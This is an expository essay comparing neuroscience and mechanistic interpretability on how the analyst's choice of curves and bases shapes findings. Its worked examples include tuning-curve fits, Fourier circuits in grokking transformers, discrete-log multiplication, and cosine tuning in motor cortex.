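# How an analyst's mathematical tools shape the mechanisms that interpretability finds

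## Background: fitted curves, bases and the parts of a network

Neuroscientists and researchers who study artificial neural networks both explain a system by describing its parts mathematically, usually with mathematics they knew before the experiment. Visual neuroscientists describe cells with Gabor functions, which are striped patches that fade towards the edge. Motor physiologists use cosines, and navigation researchers sort cells by how closely their activity matches a hexagonal grid. In mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the internal steps of trained networks, researchers use Fourier series (sums of sine and cosine waves) and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. These descriptions often fit well, but researchers in both fields disagree about how much a good fit reveals about the system and how much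 it reflects the analyst's choice of mathematics.

Several curves can fit the same neuron's responses well yet imply different preferred directions. In *Model-Free Estimation of Tuning Curves and Their Attentional Modulation*, Helmer, Kozyrev and colleagues (2016) analysed recordings from single neurons in monkey area MT, a region of visual cortex whose cells respond to the direction of motion. The monkeys saw dots moving in 12 directions, 30° apart. Most conditions showed two patterns of moving dots at once, which should produce two peaks in the response. Analysts conventionally fit bell-shaped Gaussian curves and read the cell's preferred directions off the peaks. Helmer and colleagues fitted eight families of curve, and by their test every family fitted nearly every cell. But for one example neuron, the position of one peak varied by up to 35° between the fitted curves, the other peak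 by up to 64° and the dip between them by up to 90°. An analyst who had tried only the Gaussian would have seen a good fit and missed this variation.

### Curves and bases

A *tuning curve* is the average response of a neuron, or of a unit in a network, as a function of one input variable. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, write it as f(θ) = E[r | θ], where r is the response and θ is the stimulus value. In practice, an experimenter measures the response at a few stimulus values, averages over repeats and draws a smooth curve through the averages. Kriegeskorte and Wei consider the curve a useful description but warn against treating it as a computational mechanism, because it leaves out other influences on a cell's response, such as the surrounding context and the activity of the rest of the network.

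A *parametric form* is a family of curves fixed in advance, with a few adjustable numbers. The cosine f(θ) = b + a cos(θ − φ) has three: a baseline b, a height a and a peak direction φ. Fitting means choosing the numbers that bring the curve closest to the data. Unless the height is zero, the fitted curve will have one peak, one trough directly opposite and matching sides, however the cell responds, because the family contains no other shape.

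A *basis* is a set of building-block functions or directions whose weighted sums can express any signal under study. For example, a cell might fire at 18, 10, 2 and 10 spikes per second for motion at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Listing the rate for each direction takes four numbers, but a basis of waves needs only two, as in 10 + 8 cos θ. If a second cell fires at 10 spikes per second for 0° and is silent otherwise, the list needs only one nonzero number, while the waves need three, as in 2.5 + 5 cos θ + 2.5 cos 2θ. Both bases describe both cells exactly, as any basis would, so an exact description is no evidence about either cell. A short description may be evidence, but how short it can get depends on which bases the analyst tried.

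Analysts often keep only the first few terms of a basis, which turns it into a parametric form. Three of the eight families in the monkey study were Fourier series stopped at the second, third or fourth wave.

### Scores and predictions

The usual measure of fit is *explained variance*, written R²:

R² = 1 − Σ (rᵢ − f(θᵢ))² / Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

Here rᵢ is the average response at input θᵢ, f(θᵢ) is the value of the fitted curve there, and r̄ is the mean of all responses. A score of 1 means the curve passes through every point, and 0 means it does no better than a flat line at the mean. Some studies instead report the squared correlation between prediction and response, which is more lenient because a model that predicts exactly double every response still scores 1.

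Two different curves can fit the same data with the same R². For example, one cell's measured rates, shown below, can be fitted with a cosine or with a curve that falls linearly from its peak to the opposite direction and then rises linearly back.

| Direction | 0° | 45° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 19 | not tested | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Best cosine | 18 | 15.7 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
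| Best straight-sided curve | 18 | 14.0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Each curve misses each measured rate by 1, so its squared errors add up to 4 against a total variation of 132, and R² is 0.97 for both. At 45° the curves differ by 1.7 spikes per second. A sufficiently precise recording there would tell them apart, which no number of extra repeats at the original four directions would do.

*Held-out data* are data that the analyst keeps out of the fitting and uses only to test predictions. Analysts use them mainly to detect *overfitting*, in which a flexible curve fits the noise in the data. With 12 directions, a Fourier series of 12 terms passes through every average, noise included, so it predicts the next set of recordings less well than its perfect fit suggests. Which errors the test can detect depends on which data the analyst holds out. *Multiplexing Stimulus Information through Rate and Temporal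 Codes in Primate Somatosensory Cortex* examines whether the firing of touch-sensitive neurons depends on the frequency of a stimulus as well as its amplitude. The researchers fitted a 3-parameter model and a 15-parameter model to four of five repeats of each stimulus and tested both on the fifth. This is a fair check on whether the 12 extra parameters describe anything beyond noise, but it could not have distinguished the cosine from the straight-sided curve, because the fifth repeat uses the same inputs as the other four.

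A neuron's response also varies between repeats of the same input, and a model based only on the input cannot predict this variation. The *noise ceiling* is the best score any model could reach given this variation. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* presented the same test stimuli 20 times, used the response on each repeat to predict the average of the other 19, and took the mean of the 20 scores as the ceiling. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* describes another correction, which divides a model's correlation with the neuron by the square root of the correlation between repeats. If two repeats correlate at 0.49, a perfect model would correlate with a single repeat at only 0.7, so a raw score of 0.56 is corrected to 0.8.

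*Model comparison* tests several forms on the same data, either by how well they predict held-out data or by a score that penalizes each adjustable parameter. The best-known penalized score is the Akaike information criterion, AIC = 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. Lower scores are better. By this criterion, each of the eight families in the monkey study came first for at least some cells. Gaussians did so for only 6–15% of cells, depending on the condition, and Fourier series for 72–100%. When Helmer and colleagues switched to a version of the criterion with a larger penalty per parameter, the best-scoring forms all had four or five parameters.

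They then ran the analysis on artificial recordings generated from a known curve with realistic noise. Most families again fitted most of the recordings, so quality of fit could not identify the curve that had produced them. The Akaike criterion was more reliable, but it still ranked the fourth-order Fourier series first on recordings generated from Gaussians, because of the series' extra parameters.

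### Where the analyst's tools enter

The choice of curve is one of several ways an analyst's tools shape the result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) divides every interpretability method into the questions asked of the system, the explanations allowed, and the measure of mismatch between the system and an explanation. For recordings from neurons or units, these are the inputs chosen, the functions fitted and the score used. Analysts usually also have a rule for which units to keep.

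The choice of inputs limits what the rest of the analysis can find. For example, measurements 30° apart can miss a peak that is 10° wide. The analyst then chooses which functions to fit and what kind of part to describe. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers tend to assume a phenomenon is organised at whatever level their method returned promising results, and that they should treat the choice of neuron, feature or circuit as a hypothesis to test.

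Analysts can create categories by comparing how well different curves fit. *Angular and linear speed cells in the parahippocampal circuits* fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to each cell whose firing varied with an animal's speed or head turning, then classed the cell as linear or sigmoid according to which curve had the higher R². Under this rule, a cell with R² values of 0.91 and 0.90 would get the same label as one with values of 0.9 and 0.3.

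The rule for keeping units matters most when the claim is about the shape of the fitted curve. *Relating the Structure of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* fitted 675 units with a von Mises function, a bell-shaped curve for circular variables, and for most analyses kept the 457 whose R² exceeded 0.5. This was reasonable because the preferred orientation of a poorly tuned cell means little, and changing the cut-off did not alter the conclusions about correlated noise. But the same 457 units would be poor evidence that von Mises curves describe visual cortex, because the cut-off removed the 218 units that the curve fitted poorly.

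### The parts of an artificial network

An artificial neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its *units*, or artificial neurons, are arranged in *layers*. In a standard layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple function to it, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The multipliers in those sums are the *weights*, which change during training and stay fixed afterwards. The units' outputs for a particular input are their *activations*. An *embedding* turns each input symbol, such as a word, into a list of numbers that the layers can process. The network ends by producing *logits*, raw scores for each possible answer, which a last step converts into probabilities. The transformer, the usual design for language models, combines blocks of ordinary units with attention heads, which move information between positions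 in the text. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the weights to a compiled program that someone has to reverse engineer.

The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, and the individual units are only one basis for describing it. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define a *feature* as a direction in the space of activations, or a weighted combination of a layer's units. Single units often make poor features. For example, one unit in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conclude that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, attention heads or layers. Distances between activity patterns do not determine a basis either. Kriegeskorte and Wei show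 for neurons that rotating a whole set of patterns changes each neuron's tuning curve but preserves every distance between the patterns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accordingly compare features to subatomic particles, which researchers also posit to explain what they can observe.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. For Olah and colleagues, it consists of features and the weights between them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of a circuit as a small part of the network that, when run without the rest, nearly matches the whole model's performance on a task or at least retains much of it. The paper describes this definition as deliberately dependent on the method. *Mechanism* is a broader word for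 the steps by which a system's parts turn its input into its output. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook take a similar idea from the life sciences, where a mechanism is the organised activities of functionally relevant components. However, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description.

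Researchers test a proposed circuit by *intervention*, which means removing, replacing or altering internal parts and observing the output. In activation patching, they run the network on a normal input and on a corrupted input that lacks the relevant information, then repeat one run with a single component's activation taken from the other. If the right answer leads its rival by 4 logits in the normal run and by 0 in the corrupted run, a patch that raises the corrupted run's lead to 3 restores three quarters of the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for more than one such result: patching should restore the behaviour, removal should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to held-out examples. Makou and colleagues caution that a different method of corruption may yield a different circuit for the same model and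 task.

### What full access changes

The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists advantages that no neuroscientist has. Interpretability researchers can record every unit on any number of inputs without recording noise, read all the weights, alter any unit, and share the identical network with colleagues. There can also be far fewer units to study, since human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons and the early visual layers of InceptionV1 have roughly 1,000 distinct ones. The lack of noise helps greatly with curve fitting. If the same input always produces the same activation, the noise ceiling is 1, so when a cosine explains 95% of a unit's variance, the other 5% comes from the network's computation rather than measurement error.

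The analyst must still choose inputs, functions, scores and units. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502-type processor, the chip in early Atari consoles, while it booted three video games. They had the full wiring and the state of all 3,510 transistors. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and found a few transistors strongly tuned to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. They knew from the chip's design that none of the five they showed was directly related to that brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. They also found transistors whose removal stopped one game but not the others, though no transistor is specific to a game. Jonas and Kording grant that simpler programs, each isolating one operation, could have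 made the removals more informative, so this result also depends on the choice of inputs.

Makou and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. They extracted 75 circuits from five models for one copying task, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, so an analyst could easily have reported separate mechanisms. But connections found with one set of words also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Full access to the models made this check possible, but the extraction method still returned different circuits.

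Researchers who accept all of these results still interpret a well-fitting form in three ways. The first is that familiar forms turn up because the system itself has them. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that the demands of a task and a few constraints, such as limited energy and firing rates that cannot fall below zero, predict the tuning of single neurons. The second is that the analysis produces the form, since the same inputs, functions, scores and selection rules would return it from systems that work quite differently. The third is that several descriptions of one system can be right together, each capturing real structure that the others leave implicit.

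## The view that familiar forms are found because they are there

On this view, some kinds of data and some tasks favour a particular mathematical form. Brains and networks that learn from such data or on such tasks tend to converge on that form, and analysts recognise it because they already know it. The view can be tested, because if it is true, the form should appear without anyone building it in, and it should change when the data or the task changes.

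### Filters learned from natural images

Simple cells in primary visual cortex respond to light and dark patterns at one place, at one orientation and within a limited range of stripe widths. Gabor functions have all three properties. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether a learning algorithm would arrive at the same properties from photographs alone. They treated each small image patch I(x, y) as a weighted sum of basis functions φᵢ(x, y), which are themselves small pictures. The weights aᵢ change from patch to patch, while the basis functions are shared by all patches. The algorithm adjusts both to minimise

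E = Σₓ,ᵧ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and σ sets the scale of the weights. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S and got similar results. All three favour a few large weights over many small ones. With |x|, for example, the penalty is 1 for the weights (1, 0) and 1.42 for (0.71, 0.71), which have the same sum of squares. The formula has no term for location, orientation or stripes.

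They started 192 basis functions at random values and trained them on 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenery. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority were localised, oriented and selective for a particular range of stripe widths. The learned functions matched real cells reasonably well but not exactly, being on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, against about 2 for simple cells, and covering 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency, against about 1.5. The experiment therefore supports the general character of a Gabor more than its precise formula, and it does not test how well that formula predicts real neurons.

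The algorithm does not produce Gabors from every set of images. When Olshausen and Field built artificial images from isolated pixels, it recovered the pixels, and when they used full-width gratings, it recovered the gratings. Principal components analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance, gave functions that spread across the whole patch, even on natural images. Those functions looked the same when they scrambled the alignment of the waves that make up edges. Getting Gabors thus requires both natural images and a criterion sensitive to more than correlations between pairs of pixels.

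One objection is that sparsity is itself an assumption. Olshausen and Field's *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996) explicitly treats S as a prior, a belief held in advance about how the weights are distributed. An analyst who assumes that each image has few causes may find certain building blocks only because they suit that assumption.

Later work suggests that the assumption matters less than it seems. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, showed that sparse coding and several models of how synapses change all use a learning rule of the form

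Δw ∝ x f(wᵀx)

where x is the input, w is the neuron's list of connection weights and f is a nonlinear function that differs between models. Each such rule climbs towards the filter with the highest value of some score. For five quite different choices of f, a localised, oriented filter scored higher on natural images than the alternatives they tried. A single model neuron could learn one, with no restriction on how sparsely it fired.

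This robustness has limits. Reversing the sign of f produced random-looking filters, so roughly half of the possible rules fail. Brito and Gerstner also whitened most of their images, which removes correlations between pairs of pixels. With incomplete whitening, a network of four neurons learned filters that covered most of the patch, and more localised ones appeared only in larger networks. They conclude that an experimenter who finds oriented filters cannot tell from them which learning model is correct. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer sparse coding from the filters, but it is to be expected if the images largely determine the filters' form.

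In *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025) trained small networks without a sparsity criterion to distinguish two kinds of artificial input that differed in how far correlations extended across positions. A neuron's weights became localised when individual input values clustered near two extremes, but became waves covering the whole input when the values had heavy tails. The same network can produce either form, depending on the statistics of its data. But the localised filters had no preferred orientation, so this result explains only part of the structure of a Gabor filter.

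### Why modular addition favours waves

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, with sums wrapping round to 0 when they reach the modulus p. With p = 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1. In the best-known experiments, the network receives each number as a *one-hot* list of p entries, with a 1 at the number's position and 0 everywhere else. The function 1ₐ(t), equal to 1 when t = a and 0 otherwise, describes the list for a. The list represents a number only by its position, so the network has no direct access to the number's size.

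Adding two numbers in this format is a *convolution*, an operation that combines two lists f and g as follows:

(f ∗ g)(t) = Σₛ f(s) g(t − s)

Positions wrap around modulo p. If f = 1ₐ and g = 1_b, every term is zero unless s = a and t − s = b. The result is the one-hot code for the answer, with a single 1 at t = a + b.

The Fourier transform rewrites a list as a sum of waves, where wave k has the coefficient f̂(k) = Σₜ f(t) e^(−2πikt/p). For a convolution f ∗ g, splitting t into s + (t − s) separates the double sum into two factors, so the coefficient is f̂(k)ĝ(k). The Fourier basis therefore *diagonalises* convolution, meaning that convolving with a fixed list only multiplies each wave by a number, whereas in the original format it mixes every position with every other.

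The Fourier basis is also essentially the only basis in which every convolution merely rescales each basis vector. Shifting a list forward by one position is a convolution, and it multiplies wave k by e^(−2πik/p). This factor is different for each k, so the individual waves are the only directions that the shift merely rescales.

For a one-hot input, the coefficient of wave k is e^(−2πika/p), a point on a circle whose angle is proportional to a. Multiplying two such points adds their angles, as when one turns a clock hand by a and then by b. For odd p, transforming back gives each candidate answer c the value

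(1/p) [1 + 2 Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)]

with k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2. This is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. But a network only needs the right answer to score highest, so it can leave out most of the frequencies. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the cosines are:

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
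| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

Frequency 1 alone puts the right answer, 1, only about 0.38 ahead of the runners-up. Adding frequency 2 widens the lead to about 1.60, because the two waves reinforce each other at the right answer and partly cancel at its neighbours.

### The algorithm in a trained network

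*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022) was the first published account of a transformer that adds in this way. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) set out the evidence in detail. Its main network had one layer with four attention heads and 512 ordinary units, and trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. The network soon memorised these pairs but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

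Nanda and colleagues describe the computation in three steps, with wₖ = 2πk/113. The embedding first turns a and b into their sines and cosines at a few frequencies. The attention heads and units then combine these by the identities

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

Finally, the output weights apply a similar identity to bring in each candidate answer c, and add up the frequencies:

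logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

The αₖ are the heights of the waves. Other researchers have proposed rival descriptions of the middle step for some networks, but these also start from waves.

Of the 56 possible frequencies, the embedding had appreciable weight at only six, and the rest of the network mainly used five of those: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Fitting only the heights of these five waves explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million logits, which is impressive for so few waves. The weights from the units to the logits were almost entirely made up of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The predicted sine or cosine of wₖ(a + b) explained 93–98% of the variance in the units' activity along each direction.

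The fit was looser for individual units. A quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512.

Interventions gave the strongest evidence that the network uses these waves. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits substantially increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Removing everything else cut the loss by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions from the units' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. The network can also add without the 5% of logit variance that the five waves leave unexplained. Replacing the logits with the five fitted cosines reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

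### A different task, a different basis

If the task determines the basis, a network trained on multiplication should use different waves. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying 2 by 6 then means adding their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 3⁵ = 5. Multiplication thus becomes addition of these exponents, which are called *discrete logarithms*, and by the convolution argument the natural waves run along the exponents instead of the numbers.

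Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, trained the same kind of transformer, with the same settings, to multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had analysed such networks with the ordinary Fourier basis and reported that they used all frequencies, which made the algorithm look more complicated than the one for addition. Nguyen compared the two bases on one network:

| Measure | Waves along the numbers | Waves along the exponents |
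|---|---|---|
| Prominent frequencies in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Units with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

This works as a null test of the ordinary Fourier analysis. If the method produced single-frequency units from any trained network, it would have produced them here too. It also shows how an analyst can miss a simple structure by using a familiar basis on the wrong task.

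The task fixes the order of the 112 numbers, apart from the choice of base, and a different base only relabels the frequencies. The analyst therefore can't reorder the numbers at will, which could make almost anything look periodic. But the pattern appeared in only about 80% of the networks that Nguyen trained from different random starting points. The evidence is also limited to spectra of weights and activations, without the interventions that Nanda and colleagues made.

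Waves also appear in other versions of the addition task. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports them in a transformer that adds four numbers modulo 31. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, that takes pictures of the numbers and produces a picture of their sum. In the version analysed, each number always had the same picture, so the pictures were arbitrary labels, much like one-hot lists.

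### Proofs that training leads to waves

The experiments don't explain why training should select this solution, since a network could also fit the training examples by memorising them. Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Where Do Features Come From?*, answer with a proof about the *margin*, the smallest gap on any example between the score of the right answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong one. Under suitable conditions, training with a weak penalty on large weights tends towards the greatest margin possible for weights of a given overall size. For a simple network whose units square their input, they proved that every maximum-margin solution to addition modulo *p* consists of pure cosines, provided the network has at least 4(*p* − 1) units. They also calculated the maximum margin, and their trained networks approached it.

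The same proof requires every frequency to appear in some unit, but Nanda's transformer mainly used five of 56, so the proof explains why there are waves better than why there are so few. When Edelman and colleagues used units that replace negative values with zero, as the transformer does, the weights were periodic but no longer smooth cosines.

In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how networks change during training, for a much wider class of tasks. A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, subject to a few conditions, such as every element having an inverse. Examples are the numbers under modular addition and the rotations of a cube. A *representation* assigns a matrix to each element so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is *irreducible* if it does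 not break down into smaller representations. For modular addition, each irreducible representation assigns a single complex number, e^(2πika/p), to each element a. These representations are the familiar waves.

Their theorem concerns the stage of training in which a network learns its features. It makes these assumptions:

- The network has two layers, its units square their input, and it receives the two elements as one-hot lists with separate weights.
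- It trains on the complete table of combinations, so there are no held-out pairs.
- Each unit has two lists of input weights and one of output weights. All three start in uniformly random directions and keep a fixed length, while a separate output scale stays small and constant.
- Training follows a continuous version of gradient descent on an approximate loss, which is accurate when the logits are near zero.

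Under these conditions, each unit converges with probability one to a single irreducible representation and its complex conjugate. For modular addition, this means one frequency per unit. The theorem also covers groups in which the order of multiplication matters, such as permutation groups, although researchers disagree about how trained networks multiply elements of those groups.

The argument is easiest to follow for modular addition. At each frequency, a unit has three Fourier coefficients, one for each list of weights. Each coefficient grows in proportion to the product of the other two, so a frequency with a head start grows faster. Because the lists have fixed lengths, the other frequencies shrink as it grows. Training could also come to rest in other states, such as an even mixture of two frequencies, but He and colleagues prove that training from a random start has zero probability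 of ending in one of them.

A list of weights that has become a pure cosine is a cosine whichever basis the analyst uses, so the theorem is strong evidence against the idea that Fourier analysis creates the waves. But the theorem covers less than its conclusion suggests. It describes the limit of unlimited training on the approximate loss, while He and colleagues bound the difference from the true loss only over a fixed period. It also does not cover attention, weight decay or learning from 30% of the pairs, all of which were part of the original experiment.

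### Is the Fourier basis natural?

The convolution argument depends on the one-hot format. Some researchers think the experimenter has already taken a large step by using this format, because it replaces the size of a number with a position. On this view, saying that the network simply receives two numbers makes its use of waves seem more mysterious than it is. Others reply that one-hot lists are the most neutral format, because they impose no relations between the numbers and leave the embedding free to place them along a line if that helps. This reply seems right, at least in that the format allows the network to use waves but doesn't require it to.

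Another objection is that people called the algorithm natural only after Nanda and Lieberum had published it. Almost any solution can look inevitable in hindsight, so a prediction made before anyone had looked inside the network would be more convincing. There is some evidence that people could have made one. One person reportedly came up with the algorithm independently when asked how they would solve the problem if they were a transformer, and Nanda has said that a researcher roughly predicted it. These may be the same person, and both reports are informal. Nguyen's multiplication result is better evidence because the task determined which basis to try, although earlier theoretical work had found discrete logarithms in weights that solve the problem.

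Ordinary addition is a harder case for the convolution argument. It is also a convolution of one-hot lists, because adding without wrapping round is the same as adding modulo a number larger than any of the sums. If the argument were sufficient, networks trained on ordinary addition should also learn waves. Some researchers doubt that they do, and there is some evidence that networks learn a different representation when no training example wraps round.

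A simpler solution works in that case. The embedding can turn each number back into a size, and the network can add the two sizes to get s and give each candidate c the score 2cs − c². This equals s² − (s − c)², so it is highest when c = s. For s = 8, the candidates 7, 8 and 9 score 63, 64 and 63. The method fails for addition modulo 7, where sums of 1 and 8 must give the same answer even though their sizes differ. Placing the numbers on a circle solves this, because 1 and 8 then fall on the same point. The argument for waves therefore depends on the wrap-around as well as on convolution, and there is much less reason to expect them in a network trained only on sums that don't wrap around.

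## The view that the analysis puts the form there: direction tuning in motor cortex

People who hold that the analysis produces the form usually accept that the curve fits a real pattern in the data, but doubt that it shows how the system works. Neuroscientists have argued about this since the 1980s for motor cortex, the strip of the brain that sends commands towards the muscles.

### Cosine tuning and the population vector

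Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues (1982) recorded single cells in the arm area of motor cortex while monkeys moved a handle from a central point to one of eight targets around it. Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*, put the share of active cells whose firing varied with direction at about 75%. Such a cell fired most for one direction and progressively less for directions further from it. The standard description is a cosine, which Mazzetti, Sarti and Citti (2023), in *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction*, write in essentially this form:

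f(θ) = b + k cos(θ − θp)

This is the cosine from the background section. Its height is k, and it peaks at θp, the cell's *preferred direction*. The baseline b is also the cell's mean rate. The curve also equals b + c₁ cos θ + c₂ sin θ, so ordinary linear regression can find b, c₁ and c₂. The preferred direction is the direction of the arrow (c₁, c₂), and k is the arrow's length.

One cell with this curve is a poor guide to direction. It fires equally for movements 40° to either side of its peak, and its rate hardly changes near the peak. Georgopoulos and colleagues (1986) therefore combined many cells. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length given by how far its rate is above or below its mean:

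P(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ, with wᵢ = (fᵢ(θ) − bᵢ)/kᵢ

where uᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in cell i's preferred direction. The sum P is the *population vector*. For example, take four cosine cells that prefer 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. For a movement at 30°, their weights are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. The arrows add up to (1.73, 1), which points at exactly 30°. In recordings, as Mazzetti and colleagues note, the vector points in the direction of the movement even before the hand starts to move.

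This success does not confirm that the tuning curves are cosines. If the cells' preferred directions are spread evenly round the circle, the contributions from either side of the movement direction balance for any tuning curve that is symmetrical about its peak. A population of cells with much narrower, bell-shaped curves would therefore also point the right way.

The formula was still very useful because it reduced a cell's behaviour to an angle, which researchers could map across the surface of the brain and compare between tasks. It also suited brain–computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a device. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied 73 sessions over five years in which a participant with paralysis moved a computer cursor. A linear decoder translated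 signals from two 96-channel electrode arrays into cursor velocity.

Wilson and colleagues used cosine fits to separate two ways in which the signals drift. A change in b is easy to correct by subtracting a new mean. A change in preferred direction is worse, because the old decoder then sends the cursor the wrong way. They measured the change in direction by the angle between the weights of decoders fitted at different times, which was typically about 41° within a session and 71° after a week or two. To correct for it, they inferred which target the participant had been aiming at and retrained the decoder on the inferred targets. The participant could then control the cursor for a month without supervised retraining.

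A decoder of this kind needs a reliable correlation between firing and intended movement, whatever the cause. Harrison and Murphy (2013), in *Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex*, point out that researchers have based interfaces on information about forces as well as about movements. The devices would work whichever of the two theories of motor cortex is correct.

### Why so many quantities give a cosine

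Suppose a cell's rate depends linearly on some quantity with two components, x and y:

r = b + cₓx + c_y y

If a movement in direction θ gives that quantity the value (m cos θ, m sin θ), the rate becomes

r = b + mc cos(θ − θp)

where c is the length of the arrow (cₓ, c_y) and θp is its direction. This is an exact cosine. It remains one even if the quantity is larger for some directions than for others, provided x and y are each weighted sums of cos θ and sin θ, because any such sum is a single cosine with a shifted peak.

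Many physical quantities meet this condition, including hand position, hand velocity if the monkey moves at the same speed towards every target, and a force of constant size applied by the hand. For position, Mazzetti and colleagues describe an early formula for cells that respond to where the hand is held, g(x, y) = b + αx + βy, which on a ring of targets is also a cosine of target direction. For a small movement of the hand by (Δx, Δy), a muscle's length changes by approximately gₓΔx + g_yΔy, where gₓ and g_y depend on how the muscle attaches to the arm. A cell that tracked only the length of one muscle would therefore have a preferred direction and a cosine tuning curve, and could be included in the population vector. The same is true of a cell that tracked only the muscle's velocity.

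Mussa-Ivaldi (1988) made this argument for muscles, and Sanger (1994) generalised it. Todorov (2000) built a model in which motor cortex drives muscles directly and showed that it reproduced much of the evidence for direction coding. In the same year, Scott asked whether the population vector was a neural code or an epiphenomenon. Kalaska and colleagues found similar tuning in monkeys that resisted forces from different directions without moving the arm, which Harrison and Murphy cite as a further difficulty for the idea that the cells encode movement.

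A simulation shows how this works in a system whose construction is known. Teka, Hamade and colleagues (2017), in *From the motor cortex to the movement and back again*, modelled an arm with two joints and six muscles, the spinal circuits that control them, and six populations of cortical cells. They planned a straight hand path to each of eight targets and calculated the cortical activity that would produce it, without building direction tuning into the cortical cells. Cosines fitted the length-dependent part of each muscle's force with R² above 0.95 and the feedback from the muscles' stretch sensors with R² above 0.9.

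The cortical populations were less uniform. Four of the six had an R² above 0.7, but the other two reached only 0.47 and 0.30. When Teka and colleagues made the sensory feedback 2, 5 and 10 times as strong, the R² of 0.47 rose to 0.69, 0.85 and 0.9. When they removed the feedback, it fell to 0.1. So how well a cosine fits depends on how nearly linear the whole chain from cortex to muscle is. A very good fit is some evidence that the chain is nearly linear, but it is not evidence about which quantity the cell follows.

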